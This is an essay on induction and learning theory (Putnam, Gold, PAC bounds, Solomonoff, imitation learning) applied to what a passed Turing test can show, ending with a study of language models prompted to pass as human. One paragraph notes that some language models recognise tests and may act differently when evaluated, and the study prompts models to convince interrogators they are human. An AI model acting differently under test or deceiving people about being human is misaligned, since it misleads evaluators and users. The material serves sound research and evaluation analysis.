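### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam showed in 1963 that no computer program can learn every pattern a computer could generate, so a builder can't avoid the problem by replying that most functions are patternless and needn't be learned. Putnam was arguing against Carnap's attempt to write down a logic of induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof.

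Let p be any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for the next digit. We can construct a sequence to defeat it:

1. Run p before there are any digits, and write down whichever digit it considers less likely. If it considers them equally likely, write 1.
2. Run p on the sequence so far, and again write down the less likely digit.
3. Continue in the same way forever.

Because p never gives the next digit a probability above one half, it never learns the sequence. But the sequence has a pattern that a computer can generate, because the construction is itself a program.

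For example, Laplace's rule gives the next 1 a probability of (w + 1)/(N + 2) after w ones in N digits. We write 0 when this probability is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. It starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3, returns to 1/2 and then rises to 3/5, so we write 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A child could continue this sequence, but Laplace's rule never learns it. A program that always predicts alternating digits would learn it at once, but would be defeated by an endless run of the same digit, which Laplace's rule learns easily.

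We could combine the two programs into one that learns both sequences, but the construction would then produce a third sequence that the combined program cannot learn. Every machine that learns from examples therefore has patterns it cannot learn. But the argument gives no reason to think that these patterns must include anything a person would say in an hour's conversation.

### Gold's theorem

Records of conversation show what people said, and only occasionally what they would never say. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied learners with this kind of evidence in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). His learner hears the sentences of a language one at a time, with every sentence appearing eventually, and is never told that a string of words is not a sentence. After each sentence it guesses what the language is, and it succeeds if from some point on its guess is correct and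 never changes.

Suppose a language L0 contains only "It is raining". L1 also contains "Tommy thinks that it is raining", L2 adds "Tommy thinks that Tommy thinks that it is raining", and so on. L∞ allows any number of layers. Suppose also that a learner can learn every finite language in this series. A teacher repeats "It is raining" until the learner guesses L0, as it eventually must. The teacher then adds the sentence with one layer and repeats the two until the learner guesses L1, and continues in this way forever. The learner hears every sentence of L∞, but it keeps changing its guess and so never settles on L∞. Therefore no learner can learn both L∞ and all the finite languages. Gold proved the same for any collection that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one.

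The difficulty disappears if the learner can exclude some possibilities in advance. It can guess L∞ after the first sentence if it knows the language is infinite, or always guess the smallest language that fits the sentences so far if it knows the language is finite. Corrections would also help, since a learner could guess L∞ until someone told it that a sentence had too many layers.

Gold's teacher may also present sentences in a deliberately misleading order, which ordinary speakers don't do. James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner can identify certain grammars with probabilities attached if the sentences arrive at random. If a sentence that ought to be common never appears, the learner can treat its absence as evidence that the sentence is ungrammatical. A machine that learns from records of conversation can use the same kind of evidence, but it is weak for hour-long conversations,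 the case that matters most here, because almost all possible ones are absent from the records, including the sensible ones.

### How many examples are enough

A learner that starts with a limited set of possibilities can do much better than these results might suggest. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a theory of learning that is probably, approximately correct. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, thinks anyone interested in induction should study it. Its basic result gives a sufficient number of examples:

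m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- m is the number of examples.
- H is the set of hypotheses the learner will consider, and |H| is how many there are.
- ε is the proportion of mistakes on new cases that the learner will tolerate.
- δ is the probability it will accept of getting misleading examples.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The theorem assumes that the true function is in H and that the examples and new cases are independent random draws from the same source. If so, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H that fits all m examples is wrong on at most a proportion ε of new cases.

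In the proof, a hypothesis is bad if it is wrong more often than ε. The chance that a particular bad hypothesis fits all m random examples is less than (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is no more than |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

With a single hypothesis, |H| is 1 and ln|H| is 0, so if ε is 0.003 and δ is 0.05, the bound is about 1,000. The engineers made this calculation after their machine had answered a thousand questions. A learner needs more examples than they did because it chooses its hypothesis after seeing the examples, and with many hypotheses to choose from, a bad one is more likely to fit by luck.

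Suppose H contains every program of at most 1,000 bits. There are about 2^1001 of these, so ln|H| is about 694. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, ln(1/δ) is about 6.9, and m is about 100 × 701, or 70,000 examples. Raising the length limit by one bit doubles the number of hypotheses but adds only about 69 examples.

This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because H supplies a bias. If H contained all 1,048,576 functions for the twenty yes-or-no questions, the bound with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 would be 169 random draws from only twenty questions. The learner would probably have seen every question by then, with little left to generalise to. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning methods should be understood as taking two inputs, the data and a set of hypotheses that the user chooses. We can then justify a method relative to that choice. If the choice is good, picking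 the hypothesis that fits the examples best works better than picking the one that fits worst, even though the two methods perform equally in Wolpert's average.

The bound also gives a rough estimate of how many examples a machine might need to learn to converse. Turing thought 10^9 binary digits of storage would be enough for the imitation game. If some program of that length gives acceptable replies, the bound with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 is about 70 billion examples. This is far fewer than the 10^750 replies in Block's tree, but far more than one person could supply. If Aunt Bertha made a thousand remarks a day for eighty years, she would make about 29 million. A machine that learned to duplicate her would therefore need to start with more than the assumption that some program of 10^9 bits will work, perhaps with a program it had already learned from other people.

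The basic bound works only when H is finite, but a more general version replaces ln|H| with the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the hypotheses are. It is the largest number of cases that the hypotheses in H can label in every possible way. For example, each hypothesis might label the numbers in some interval yes and all others no. These hypotheses can label two numbers in all four ways, but they cannot label three numbers yes, no, yes in order, so the VC dimension is 2 even though there are infinitely many intervals. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite number of examples is enough for every source they might come from.

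Aaronson thinks the most serious weakness is the assumption that new cases come from the same source as the examples. This assumption fits a student who prepares for an exam by doing last year's problems, but not a scientist who predicts a phenomenon unlike any observed before. A judge in the imitation game can try to ask kinds of questions that were not among the machine's examples, and the bound does not cover those.

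### Finding the rule

The theorem also assumes that the learner can find a hypothesis that fits the examples, which may be the hardest part. Turing defied anyone to predict the replies of his small Manchester program, which used 1,000 units of storage. If a unit is one binary digit, as in his other figures, the program was roughly the size of the 1,000-bit programs for which about 70,000 examples are enough. The proof also applies to replies that are sixteen-figure numbers, as the program's were, rather than yes or no. At two seconds a reply, an observer who typed in random numbers could collect 70,000 replies in about 39 hours. With 99.9 per cent probability, any program of at most 1,000 bits that fitted them all would predict at least 99 per cent of the replies to new random numbers.

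But she would still have to find such a program among about 10^301 candidates. A computer that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36. So Turing's challenge could be very hard even though a weekend's replies contain enough information to meet it.

A cleverer search might avoid testing most of the candidates, and nobody can say how hard Turing's particular program was to work out. But Aaronson explains why no efficient method is likely to succeed in every case. Cryptographers believe that there are simple programs, each controlled by a short secret key, whose outputs no efficient procedure can tell from random ones. If they are right, no efficient learner can predict these outputs from examples, because doing so would distinguish them from random ones. The difficulty also extends to programs that weren't designed to hide how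 they work. An efficient method that could always infer certain kinds of grammar from random examples, with labels showing which were ungrammatical, could also break RSA, a widely used encryption system. Gold's learner lacked such labels, but having them does not remove this obstacle. Children do learn to talk, which suggests that human languages are easier cases, or that children start with a bias that makes them easier.

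### Solomonoff's preference for short programs

A 1,000-bit limit on program length excludes a program of 1,001 bits. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed including programs of every length but giving shorter ones more weight. If a general-purpose computer is fed random coin tosses as its program, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). Solomonoff's prior for a sequence x, written M(x), is the probability that the computer's output begins with x. The probability that the next digit is 1, given x, is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

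If a 20-bit program prints 1 forever and the shortest program that prints a thousand 1s and then a 0 has 50 bits, the first has about a billion (2^30) times the weight of the second. Both programs begin by printing a thousand 1s, so observing those 1s doesn't change the ratio. The method then predicts another 1 because it gave more weight to the shorter program from the start.

The method also learns quickly when a short program exists. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the observed sequence. M gives the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−1000), however long it continues. Each time the method gives the correct next digit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

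Because the method learns every sequence that a computer can generate, Putnam's argument implies that no computer can carry it out. A computer cannot calculate M exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more and there is no general way to identify them. It can approximate M by running more and more programs for longer and longer. But if it follows a fixed procedure for deciding when to stop and make a prediction, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence that it fails to learn.

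The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language with a very short instruction for "print a thousand 1s and then a 0", the method might predict a 0 after the thousandth 1. Translating a program from one language into another adds a fixed number of bits, and Aaronson argues that such differences matter less as learning problems get larger. He applies this to Goodman's "grue", since a language with "grue" but not "green" needs only one extra definition to express "green". However, Sterkenburg notes that for any sequence, a suitable choice of language can make the difference as large as we like. For any computable predictor, one can even choose a language in which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's method.

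Advocates consider these drawbacks acceptable. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the computable possibilities include essentially any natural environment we can conceive of, and the method agrees with our intuitions about induction. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Sven Neth objects that advocates cannot answer both problems at once. They can answer the choice of language by saying that the ideal methods eventually agree, or uncomputability by using approximations, but the approximations need not eventually agree. Sterkenburg concludes that asking which bias a real learner has is more useful than regarding the learner as an approach to a universal one. The preference for short programs has a further disadvantage for a machine that must match people, because the shortest program that fits someone's past replies may leave out quirks that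 will affect the next one.

### Imitation over time

Solomonoff's method is given the correct digit after each prediction, whatever it predicted, but a machine that talks or acts in a person's place has to continue from its own last step. The simplest way to train such a machine is behavioural cloning, in which it learns from recordings of an expert to predict what she does in each situation. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that small errors can compound, because what the machine does affects the situations it meets later.

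Suppose a machine learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, and errs with probability ε at each step in situations like those in the recordings. Its first error puts the car too close to the edge of the road, a position the recordings do not cover because the good driver was never there. In the worst case, the machine then gets every later step wrong too. The chance that it has erred by step t is about εt when this is small, and adding these chances over T steps gives about εT²/2 mistakes. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not affect later steps. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the mistakes, until they approach the total number of steps.

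Conversation has the same structure, since the right reply depends on the history, which includes the machine's earlier replies. If a machine imitating Aunt Bertha says that she has no sister, and the judge remembers that she mentioned one, he will ask about it. The recordings may contain no conversation in which Aunt Bertha denied having a sister and had to explain herself. A person who misspoke would usually notice and correct the mistake, but the machine would have to extrapolate, and a strange explanation would take it still further from its examples.

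One remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the machine gets itself into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a method that lets the machine act while the expert says what she would have done at each point. The machine then learns from the new examples together with the old ones, and the process repeats. DAgger did better than earlier methods at teaching programs to steer in a racing game, with a human expert, and to play Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

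Consulting the expert helps most when mistakes are recoverable. If the expert could get the car back on course within a few steps of a steering mistake, the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, rather than T². Her advice can't help after an irreversible mistake, such as driving off a cliff. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that, in the worst case, questioning the expert works no better than learning from recordings alone.

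Recordings can also be more useful than the older analysis implied. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning with a different measure of error that penalises the learner more when it gave the expert's action a lower probability. They found that the number of recordings needed grows only in proportion to T if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the learner uses one rule throughout. In their experiments with a simulated walker, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. But people do not always do the same thing in the same situation, and for experts whose actions vary, they found that growth with T² is sometimes unavoidable unless a condition similar to recoverability holds.

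To duplicate Aunt Bertha with DAgger, a builder could show her the machine's conversations and ask what she would have said next. She can correct the denial about her sister, but she may find it hard to say how she would have continued after making that denial herself. To match a population, the builder could ask many people to continue the machine's unfinished conversations and record the proportion who give each reply. Both methods would add examples from situations where the machine goes wrong, which a larger set of ordinary recordings might never include.

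### Extrapolating as people do

A machine that has to match people must give the answer they would give, whereas in most uses of machine learning it must find the correct one. A machine that continues 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 31 has followed a real mathematical pattern, the maximum number of regions formed by joining points on a circle with straight lines, but most people would write 32. Wolpert's learner must therefore align with the functions that describe how people extrapolate, including when they do it badly.

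Turing expected a taught machine to have some human fallibility without special coaching, because learned processes never give completely certain results. That is a reason to expect mistakes, but not the same mistakes that people make. The wrong answer in his specimen dialogue is a typical human slip. Adding 34957 and 70764 requires carrying a 1 from the tens to the hundreds, and someone who forgets it but does everything else correctly gets 105621. A machine that was wrong equally often but answered 480213 would immediately be recognisable as a machine.

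Even a record of human mistakes can be generalised in more than one way. Suppose a machine has seen many people do sums such as 68 + 57, with one carry to remember, and 3 per cent of them answered 115 because they forgot it. One learner might infer that people get 3 per cent of sums wrong. Another might infer that they forget each carry with a probability of 3 per cent. Both fit the record, but Turing's sum has three carries to remember, so the first learner would get it wrong 3 per cent of the time and the second about 9 per cent. If people really do forget carries independently, the second learner has the right bias for matching them, though the first would make fewer mistakes on such sums.

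## How much a passed behavioural test can establish

Both of those learners would pass a test of single-carry sums, since each gets about 3 per cent of them wrong. To tell which one she had, an examiner would need to set sums with more carries. Her results cover only the sums she set, and the four views differ on what else she can conclude from them. Someone who thinks a complete list would be enough knows that a table could pass, so for him a pass need not show any ability to handle new sums. Someone persuaded by Hume will say that the results alone don't establish how the machine would answer any other sum. Those who think the machine follows rules, whether written or learned, can treat a pass as evidence about the rules, which also apply to the sums she left out.

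### Definition, proof or evidence

If the Turing test defines thinking, a machine that passes it thinks, and no further evidence could show otherwise. Block distinguished two versions of this idea. The cruder one identifies intelligence with actually passing, so an intelligent person who failed because of a headache would count as unintelligent. The other identifies intelligence with a disposition to pass, so a single failure matters less, but a single pass is also less conclusive because the machine may have been lucky. Even someone who accepts this second definition therefore has to infer the disposition from a few performances.

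*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) compares two attitudes to behavioural definitions of intelligence. Some people think intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy who coughs and stays in bed may be faking. Others think it is like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it sounds silly to say he is only pretending to be fluent. But this assumes that the questioner could have raised any subject and that Pietro was not reciting a memorised script.

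Passing the test would deductively prove general capacity only if no machine without that capacity could pass. But a monkey hitting keys at random could produce an hour of sensible replies, though the chance is astronomically small. Longer or repeated tests reduce the chance without making it zero. The finite-query theorem shows that passing is not deductive proof for machines that do not rely on luck either.

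Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, treated a pass as inductive evidence. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, quotes him as saying that he believes other people think because this belief is part of a theory that explains their actions. He saw no reason why he could not learn about a computer's thinking in the same way. Moor (2001), in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, defended the same position and rejected the common view that the test is an operational definition. He held that a pass gives good grounds for concluding that a computer thinks, though later evidence could overturn that conclusion.

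Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that a better explanation of a machine's success is that it follows a particular computational procedure. Moor thought the explanation by intelligence was at least as good. Both can be true, since a person's neurons also follow some procedure when she thinks. Shieber finds it harder to choose between "the machine is intelligent" and "the machine is looking up its replies in a table", because it is difficult to say which explanation is better without assuming the answer. However, a machine that relies on a table will fail when the judge goes beyond its entries, so the judge can test that explanation by asking about unusual things.

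*A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* argues that we learn nothing from Moor's reading about what intelligence is, except that success in the game indicates it. Proudfoot adds that this reading conflicts with a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing agreed with the mathematician Max Newman that examiners may not go behind the scenes to criticise the machine's method. These are good objections to Moor's interpretation of Turing. They matter less to an engineer who wants to know whether the machine's next reply will be acceptable, because she needs evidence about its behaviour, whatever intelligence turns out to be.

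Proudfoot also observes that the imitation game measures how the interrogator responds, and that an interrogator can be fooled by a machine whose behaviour is unlike a person's, perhaps because he is gullible. So an engineer who concludes from a pass that a machine has a general capacity makes two inferences. She infers from the interrogator's verdicts that the tested replies were acceptable, and from those replies that the untested ones would be too.

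### Shieber's argument from random conversations

Shieber tried to make the second inference almost as secure as a proof. He borrowed the idea of an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced to computer science in 1985. In such a proof, a verifier questions a prover, makes some choices at random, and accepts a small, known chance of error.

In one example, Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures, so that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. Victoria secretly picks one of the networks at random, scrambles it, and asks Peter which one it came from. If the structures differ, Peter can work out the answer every time. If they are the same, the scrambled network gives him no clue and he has to guess, so his chance of getting twenty correct answers in a row is about one in a million. Twenty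 correct answers therefore convince Victoria without her having to compare the networks herself, which might take her far too long.

Shieber offers this as an analogy for the Turing test. Bradford and Wollowski (1994), in *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, had already modelled the test as an interactive proof in the strict mathematical sense. They found that it can distinguish people from machines with arbitrarily high probability, provided that human intelligence includes machine intelligence and that no machine with limited resources can simulate human intelligence. But the second condition assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether a machine can simulate a person, so the result cannot settle that question.

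Shieber's own procedure has three steps:

1. Draw k sequences of remarks at random from all possible sequences.
2. Put each one to the machine and judge whether its replies are sensible.
3. Accept the machine if its replies are sensible in more than three quarters of the cases.

He says that a machine has a general capacity if it would reply sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences, whether or not anyone ever tries them. He doesn't require it to succeed every time, because people don't either. A false positive occurs when a machine without this capacity passes. If t_l is the threshold for having the capacity (1/2) and t_s is the pass mark (3/4), the probability of a false positive is less than e^(−ck), where

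c = (t_s − t_l)² / (2(1 − t_l))

To derive this, suppose a machine would fail in exactly half of all cases. We expect it to fail k/2 times in k random conversations, but it passes only if it fails fewer than k/4 times, less than half the expected number. The Chernoff bound puts the chance of falling short of an expected number μ by more than a fraction δ below e^(−μδ²/2). Here μ is k/2 and δ is 1/2, so the chance is less than e^(−k/16), and c is 1/16, or 0.0625. A worse machine is even less likely to pass.

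| Conversations (k) | Limit from the formula | Shieber's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 520 | 1 in 500 |
| 300 | 1 in 140 million | 1 in 10^10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^27 | 1 in 10^27 |

Shieber's figure for 300 conversations is wrong. The formula gives about 7 in 10^9, some seventy times what he reports. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006), a shorter version of the argument, contains the same mistake. Shieber adds that at the rate he reports, we would expect no false positives even if we tested a population the size of humanity. With eight billion incapable machines, the formula allows nearly sixty false positives. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and a sharper version of the Chernoff bound puts the chance below 1 in 10^17, so his conclusion still holds.

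A machine that talks nonsense in 49 per cent of conversations would match a person poorly, so an examiner might want a higher threshold. If she requires a capacity of 90 per cent and sets the pass mark at 95 per cent, c falls to 0.0125, and she needs about 1,660 conversations to keep false positives below one in a billion. If she requires 99 per cent and sets the pass mark at 99.5, she needs about 16,600. Shieber points out that the pass mark must also be low enough for people to pass. If people reply sensibly 99 per cent of the time, a pass mark of 99.5 would fail most of them in a long test.

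### From a small error rate to a conclusion

The formula gives the chance that an incapable machine passes. Shieber restates this as the chance that a machine that has passed is incapable, which is a different quantity. Suppose only one machine in a million has the capacity, and an examiner holds 100 conversations with each of a million machines. The formula allows up to about 1,900 incapable machines to pass alongside the one capable machine, so she should still doubt any machine that passes. With 1,000 conversations per machine, she would expect far fewer than one incapable machine to pass, and could be confident that a machine that passed was capable. Her starting probability that a machine is capable still matters, but a long enough test can overcome any value above zero.

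Shieber thinks his method avoids a difficulty with ordinary induction. Someone who draws many red marbles from a jar usually goes on to accept that all the marbles are red, whereas an interactive proof ends with a probability and doesn't require that step. This is an advantage, but the engineers still have to decide from that probability whether to let the machine talk to the public. How high it should be depends on how much harm a bad reply could do.

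Adding more conversations to the test does not correct for a poor judge. Suppose a machine replies sensibly in 45 per cent of conversations, and the judge approves all of these and mistakenly approves 60 per cent of the rest. The judge then approves 78 per cent in total, which is above the pass mark. A longer test makes this machine more likely to pass.

### Memorisation and the size of the universe

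Block's machine would pass any number of these tests. Shieber argues that a machine small enough to fit inside the universe could not pass this way in even a short conversation, because the number of entries in its lookup table grows exponentially with the conversation's length. Covering only half the conversations helps little, since it reduces the table only as much as shortening every conversation by one binary choice.

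He estimates the universe's storage capacity by supposing that each smallest meaningful unit of volume holds one binary digit, or bit. This gives at most 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. He then uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English text contains about one bit per character, or five per word, because much of each sentence is predictable from what came before. Since log₂(10^200) is about 670, there are as many likely texts of 670 characters as bits in the universe. That is about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If the universe could store 10^1200 bits, the conversation would still need only about 800 words.

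The tree version of Block's machine branches only at the judge's remarks, so the 140 words should be the judge's. Block's own guess about the variety of English, 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, is also lower than Shannon's. On that guess, the judge would need fourteen sentences, or 280 words, to exceed 10^200 possibilities, but the conversation would still last only a few minutes.

Shieber cites the holographic principle against Block's suggestion that infinitely divisible matter could hold the tapes. Under this principle, the area of a region's boundary limits how much information the region can hold, however finely matter divides. This lowers his estimate of the universe's capacity to 10^120 bits. He compares the principle to relativity, although physicists have reached it by theoretical argument and have not confirmed it by experiment.

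The same calculation gives a much shorter test for a machine of known size. A one-terabyte memory holds about 8 × 10^12 bits, and the base-two logarithm of that number is about 43, so about nine words from the judge would be enough. But if those words are "Hello, how are you today? Where are you from?", a small table will contain a good reply. The calculation holds only if the judge's remarks are as varied as English allows, and polite openings are much less varied.

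Shieber's argument excludes only machines that store a separate reply for each conversation. A program that combines stored phrases with rules, as Block suggested, may need far less memory. Shieber aimed to show that Block's argument fails to prove that an unintelligent machine could pass, and he does not claim that whatever passes must be intelligent.

### Which conversations, and who chooses them

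Shieber allows the set of possible conversations to be infinite, but nobody can draw from an infinite list with equal probability for every item. A limit on length makes this possible, but if all strings of 500 characters are equally likely, McDermott's figures imply that only about 1 in 10^621 consists of ordinary words. A machine that always replied "I can't read that. Is your keyboard working?" would give a sensible answer to almost every string, so it would have a general capacity for conversation by Shieber's definition.

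The examiner could draw only from meaningful sentences, but a random series of those is not a conversation, because a judge's second remark usually depends on the reply to her first. Drawing judges at random from some population and letting each talk as she likes would be more realistic. The calculation then applies to the proportion of conversations with such judges that go well. If one conversation in 500 turns to a recent bereavement, a test of a thousand conversations has a 14 per cent chance of including none of these. A machine that always responds cruelly to the bereaved would probably fail one or two of the thousand conversations, but would still pass the test easily.

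Real judges choose their questions deliberately. Shieber notes that a judge who bases each question on earlier answers can, in theory, be much less likely to make a mistake than one who asks at random. This is plausible for a skilled judge who is looking for faults. But e^(−ck) no longer describes the test when questions are chosen this way, and nobody has a formula for how well a particular judge finds faults.

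A judge can also make a test too easy by keeping to topics she knows the machine handles well. Shieber says people who work on language programs call this a "cooked demo". It can impress an audience because only the judge knows how she chose her questions. Someone who reads a transcript therefore learns less than the judge did. He can see that the replies were good, but not whether the questions were a fair sample or how many worse conversations were thrown away.

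Separate tests must also be independent. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other, much as Jones copied moves between two grandmasters. Each judge finds the conversation sensible because she is talking to the other judge. Even a thousand tests run this way would not show what the program could say without a person's remarks to relay.

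The calculation also assumes that the machine behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Some Volkswagen diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test, but exceeded them on the road. Some trained language models can also recognise tests. In the behaviour function, a test conversation and an ordinary one are different histories if the machine can distinguish them by their content, so a random sample of test conversations contains no ordinary ones. Testers can avoid this problem by drawing the sample from ordinary conversations and judging them afterwards, so that the machine has no test to detect.

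### How far random sampling answers Hume

Hume argued that no demonstration could establish that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. For a fixed machine and a fixed stock of questions, random sampling comes close to providing one. Suppose a machine gets ten of twenty questions right. There are 125,970 ways of choosing twelve questions to ask it, and only 1,245 of these, about 1 per cent, include nine or more of the ten it gets right. This is true whichever ten questions the machine gets right. The calculation does not assume that similar questions have similar answers or that nature is uniform, so it would hold even if someone had chosen the machine's answers by tossing a coin.

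So we can prove that most large samples roughly resemble the stock they come from. In 1947 the philosopher Donald Williams based a general justification of induction on this fact. But it concerns samples as a group, and the engineers have only one. To apply it, they need a reason to think theirs is not one of the misleading 1 per cent. Their reason is that they chose the questions with dice or a computer's random numbers, which did not favour any selection. This is a matter of fact, which they believe because of past experience with dice and computers. They therefore still rely on induction, but about a device they can check separately rather than about the machine they are testing.

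Random sampling also deals with the engineers' version of Goodman's puzzle, in which the machine's answers are right only for the questions on their list. If the makers finished the machine before anyone drew the questions, it could be right on only those questions only by an extraordinary coincidence.

Random sampling does not help with Goodman's original example, which involved time. A machine might answer well until midnight on 31 December and badly ever after. No behavioural test this year could distinguish it from a machine that goes on answering well, because nobody can yet sample the questions that people will type next year. The engineers can check that the program does not consult a clock and that nobody plans to alter it, but they must still assume that the computer will go on running the program as it has so far, and that the public will go on asking questions like those in the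 stock. Hume's dilemma applies to both assumptions, however many conversations the engineers sampled.

### Tests for machines with few internal states

Some knowledge of how a machine works can be more useful than a random sample. Suppose a lamp with one button is off at first, comes on when we press the button, and goes off when we press it again. If we know that the lamp has at most two internal states, that the button always has the same effect in a given state, and that each state is either on or off, we can deduce how it will respond to every future press. Only one of its states can be off, so the second press must have returned it to the state it started in. The lamp will therefore keep alternating as we press the button, and we know this after two presses without any induction from past presses to future ones.

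If the lamp might have three states, two presses are not enough. The second press could have put it in a new off state, where it stays however often we press it. A third press that turns the lamp on again rules this out, because we have then seen what a press does in every state the lamp can reach. In general, if there are at most n states, n presses are enough. But for any number of presses, there is a lamp with one more state than presses that alternates throughout the test and then stops changing. Without a limit on the number of states, no finite test can identify the lamp.

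Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that for any finite experiment on a machine, there is another machine that would have given the same results, even though a different experiment could distinguish the two. He also showed that, for a large class of machines, a finite experiment is enough to identify the machine if we know a limit on its number of states.

In 1978 the computer scientist Tsun Chow published a method that engineers can use to construct tests of whether a machine conforms to a design. They need a reliable way to return the machine to its starting state. From there, they use input sequences that together make it take every step in the design, and they follow each sequence with further inputs that would reveal whether the machine had reached the right state. For the two-state lamp, looking at it is enough to tell. If the machine might have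 more states than the design, they also insert, before those further inputs, every possible sequence of extra inputs whose length is no greater than the number of extra states. A machine that passes all the tests must match the design in every case, provided that it has no more states than the engineers assumed.

The number of test sequences grows exponentially with the number of extra states. With two possible inputs and twenty extra states, the longest inserted sequences alone number 2^20, or about a million. A memory of only 1,000 bits can be in 2^1000 states, so for a machine that can hold a conversation the method would be as hopeless as trying every conversation. The method also requires a design that gives the right response in every case, which nobody has for a human being. The lamp example still shows that a finite test can support a conclusion about infinitely many cases, but the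 conclusion depends on a limit on the number of states, which we have to learn from the lamp's maker or by opening the lamp up.

### French's and Harnad's tests

A machine can fail every question of a certain kind and still score well if ordinary judges seldom ask such questions. In 1990 Robert French suggested questions that draw on associations people are hardly aware of having. An interrogator might ask the respondent to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or dry leaves as a hiding place. She would put the same questions to many people beforehand and compare the machine's ratings with theirs. She could also measure how much faster the respondent recognises "butter" as a word after seeing "bread". French thought only something that had experienced the world as people do would match their results.

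According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, French concluded that the test guarantees only "culturally-oriented intelligence", and that no machine would ever pass it. The Encyclopedia replies that anything with this kind of intelligence is still intelligent, so his argument doesn't show that an unintelligent machine could pass. His questions are useful for testing whether a machine matches people because they cover behaviour that polite conversation leaves out. They are better suited to comparing a machine with a population than to judging a single respondent, since many people have unusual opinions about cereal names.

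The weak point in French's argument is his claim about experience. People write about leaves, breakfast and hiding places, and what they write may reflect the associations he wanted to test. A machine could perhaps learn the usual ratings from text without having walked through leaves. If it did, its success would show that it matches people on questions of this kind, but not that it learned to do so the same way.

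Stevan Harnad's Total Turing Test extends the test from words to actions. According to Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, it requires a robot that can do everything people can do with objects and other people, in a way that people cannot distinguish from how a real person does it. Harnad argued that people can do much more than type messages, and that we judge whether others have minds by everything they do. Hauser traces the idea back to René Descartes, who in 1637 proposed two ways to recognise a machine in human form. It would be unable to give a suitable answer to whatever people said to it, and it would sooner or later fail at some of the things that people do by understanding.

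Hauser objects that this standard is much stricter than our ordinary one. We say that a dog wants to go out without expecting it to hold a conversation, and the full test might exclude people who are blind, deaf or paralysed. He also finds Harnad inconsistent. Harnad held that no behaviour is evidence of another mind, because only the candidate can know whether it has experiences, yet he recommended his test as scientifically better than Turing's. Hauser questions how one test can provide better evidence than the other if neither provides any.

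These objections are less serious if the test is for matching human behaviour rather than for having a mind. A dog behaves differently from a person, and so does a machine that can describe how to tie a shoelace but cannot tie one. Another of Hauser's arguments still applies. Harnad suspected that the ability to use language depends on the ability to deal with physical things. If so, Hauser says, a conversation already tests both, and the robot is unnecessary. But this would show at most that a machine has some physical abilities if it talks well. It might still tie shoelaces much more clumsily than people do, and typed questions would not reveal that.

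Drawing a sample of situations for Harnad's test is difficult. An examiner can run ten thousand typed conversations overnight on copies of the same program, but she cannot easily arrange ten thousand dinners, quarrels and missed trains. Nor can she easily say what it would mean to choose them at random from everything that might happen to a person. A robot that behaved like a person in a few hundred such situations would have shown more varied abilities than any machine that only types, but the examiner would have much less basis for calculating how often it would fail in other situations.

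## How closely language models have matched people

Typed conversations are much easier to sample than dinners and quarrels, and researchers have run enough of them to compare language models with people. Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness, who competed with a machine witness to seem human. The interrogator exchanged messages of at most 300 characters with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the one who seemed human. Interrogators did not find out after each round whether they had been right.

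The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. A minimal prompt told the language models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. It also gave them the players' instructions, recent news and local details such as which courses the students could take. A persona prompt added the character of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

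| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
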